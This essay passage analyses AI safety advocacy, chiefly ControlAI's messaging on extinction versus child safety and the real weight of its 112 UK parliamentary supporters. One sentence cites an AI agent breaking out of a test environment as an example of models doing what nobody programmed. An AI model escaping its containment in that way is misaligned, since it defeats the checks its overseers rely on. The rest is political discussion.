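On the advocates' side, the nearest case is a past campaign against deepfakes, fake images and videos that AI makes of real people. It was run by ControlAI, a British group that wants to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Its adviser Gabriel Alfour has since written that the group began with short campaigns to get funding going, and later raised the money to concentrate on extinction. Oliver Habryka, an ally who also wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, criticized the deepfakes campaign on LessWrong, the forum he runs.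 He called it misleading and guessed that it was in bad faith, because its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said that Habryka had never sent him the argument. Nobody produced a document showing that ControlAI didn't care about deepfakes.

### "The most elastic word in Washington"

The Dossier turned the suspicion into a general charge. Schachtel calls "safety" "the most elastic word in Washington" because it can mean protecting children in one sentence and suppressing inconvenient speech in the next. On this account, effective altruists talk to conservatives about children because they can't state their actual goals.

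Humans First gave the charge some support, though its organisers said nothing false in either Florida or Manhattan. The group made the AI Bill of Rights its main cause in Florida, but a Spitfire News reporter who attended its Manhattan meeting found that organisers mentioned the bill only briefly, during questions. Nearly everyone in that audience raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance, and the bill would probably have required age checks that many of them would have hated.

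One reply is that the two dangers share a cause. Companies don't fully understand or control what their models do, so a chatbot can encourage a child to self-harm and an agent can break out of a test environment, though nobody programmed either behaviour. I find this persuasive as an account of the cause, but much less so as an argument for a shared remedy. Checking a user's age doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer system, so an advocate still has to argue separately for testing.

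A stronger reply is to give every audience the same account. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British parliament, advises in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* against changing the message to please a party, because people will notice the inconsistency. Her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." An advocate who follows it can still spend most of a meeting on children, as long as they would be comfortable with the people they met the week before hearing a recording of it.

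### What surveys say about the two worries

People do seem to care more about harms close to home, as the Seismic Foundation's ranking of concerns about AI suggested.

The best experimental evidence on the subject comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, showing participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society, or its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophic risks made them more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms.

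That weakens an objection from critics such as Gebru, who fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It also suggests that advocates can raise both subjects without one displacing the other. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, while an advocate needs to know about support for a bill. The immediate harms they studied were things like bias and misinformation, and they didn't label anything as effective altruist.

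Researchers could test whether leading with child safety answers the charge by describing the same safety rule to two groups, citing a child's death to one and the risk of extinction to the other, and then telling half of each group that effective altruists were behind the rule. If the effective altruist label lowers support by the same number of points in both groups, leading with children has raised support without answering the charge. The label might even lower support more in the child-safety group, because people who had just read about a child's death may resent learning that the sponsors had another motive.

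### The case for saying "extinction"

*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that advocates worry about whether extinction sounds respectable, when the real problem is that most politicians have never heard the case. Alfour describes four steps: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them, and getting them to act. ControlAI skips persuasion because, in his experience, people who understand the risk already care about staying alive.

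Alfour uses "spectre" to mean a habit of finding clever alternatives to telling people that AI may kill everyone. For example, a philanthropist funds technical research, or a policy expert joins a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction to politicians. Each choice is defensible on its own, but Alfour thinks the pattern has left the public ten years behind the companies. He also argues that many people would consider it dishonest to advise governments about AI without making clear that you believe it may kill everyone.

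ControlAI says on its home page that it fears AI could cause extinction. Opponents who call it effective altruist, such as a Republican who thinks this fear is absurd, can still attack its beliefs. But they can't accuse it of using child safety to hide its fear of extinction, at least since it stopped campaigning on deepfakes.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that protests about a future superintelligence can rally only a limited number of people, and that the movement raised the alarm before building a broad coalition. Alfour would say that raising the alarm is how the coalition gets built. His main evidence comes from Westminster.

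### What 112 supporters amount to

Alfour writes that in just over a year ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers and won 112 supporters for a campaign about binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. He presents this as proof that the experts who advised softer language were wrong.

García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than a hundred people signed it, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the Bishop of Oxford.

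ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which they signed, is milder than the summary suggests. Its first part reports that scientists and heads of AI companies "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A signatory can accept that they said this without agreeing with them. In the second part, the signatories themselves say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and in the third they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

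One critic on LessWrong counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. The others sat in the unelected House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the MPs at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Thirty-three MPs signed an unrelated motion on AI that same month.

Persuasion was also harder than the two numbers suggest. With 112 supporters and 150 briefings, it looks as if three in four politicians said yes, but a later review by lgonza and a co-author, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, puts the rate at about 48.5% among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI. By 5 May 2026 the group had held over 160 meetings and had 125 supporters. At that rate, 160 meetings would have produced about 78 supporters, and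 the other 47 or so would have signed without a meeting or before it began. Politicians who agree to meet strangers about AI are also likely to be more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

Almost half of people who take a meeting is still a lot. The review compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest. Its writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, which they disclose, and they counted every kind of parliamentarian together. Counting only MPs changes the ranking:

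| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI did this with about three staff working on parliament, no contacts there, and a subject few MPs knew. The other campaigns began with a familiar cause, and the Big Ask only asked MPs to sign a motion. But the Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act.

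ControlAI has made some progress towards a law. Its supporters led two debates in the Lords in January 2026. In March, eleven MPs backed an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including fifteen former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They were fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the softer statement by May, but they were making a far more demanding request.

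The government refused, telling reporters that the bill was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. A month later, ministers still couldn't agree on how far any AI rules should go, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

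Supporters may also want different things. A politician can sign a statement that mentions extinction and still want the country to build more AI. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that companies were racing towards an existential threat. But she began by complaining that Britain was "being left behind when it comes to AI development", and her idea of success includes serious investment in British AI.

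Alfour expected some of these objections. He asked readers who wanted to reply that his evidence came only from Britain, or that a signature isn't a law, to consider why those were their first thoughts. This is a poor answer because it attributes disagreement to a fault in the person who disagrees, which is also how the effective altruist label works.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from Britain, and critics use the label mostly in the United States. A British peer risked little by signing, and no president was calling the campaign's allies traitors. According to the review, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. A much better test of Alfour's argument would be how many of those members sign a statement that uses the word "extinction" in a year when the Pentagon mocks effective altruists online.
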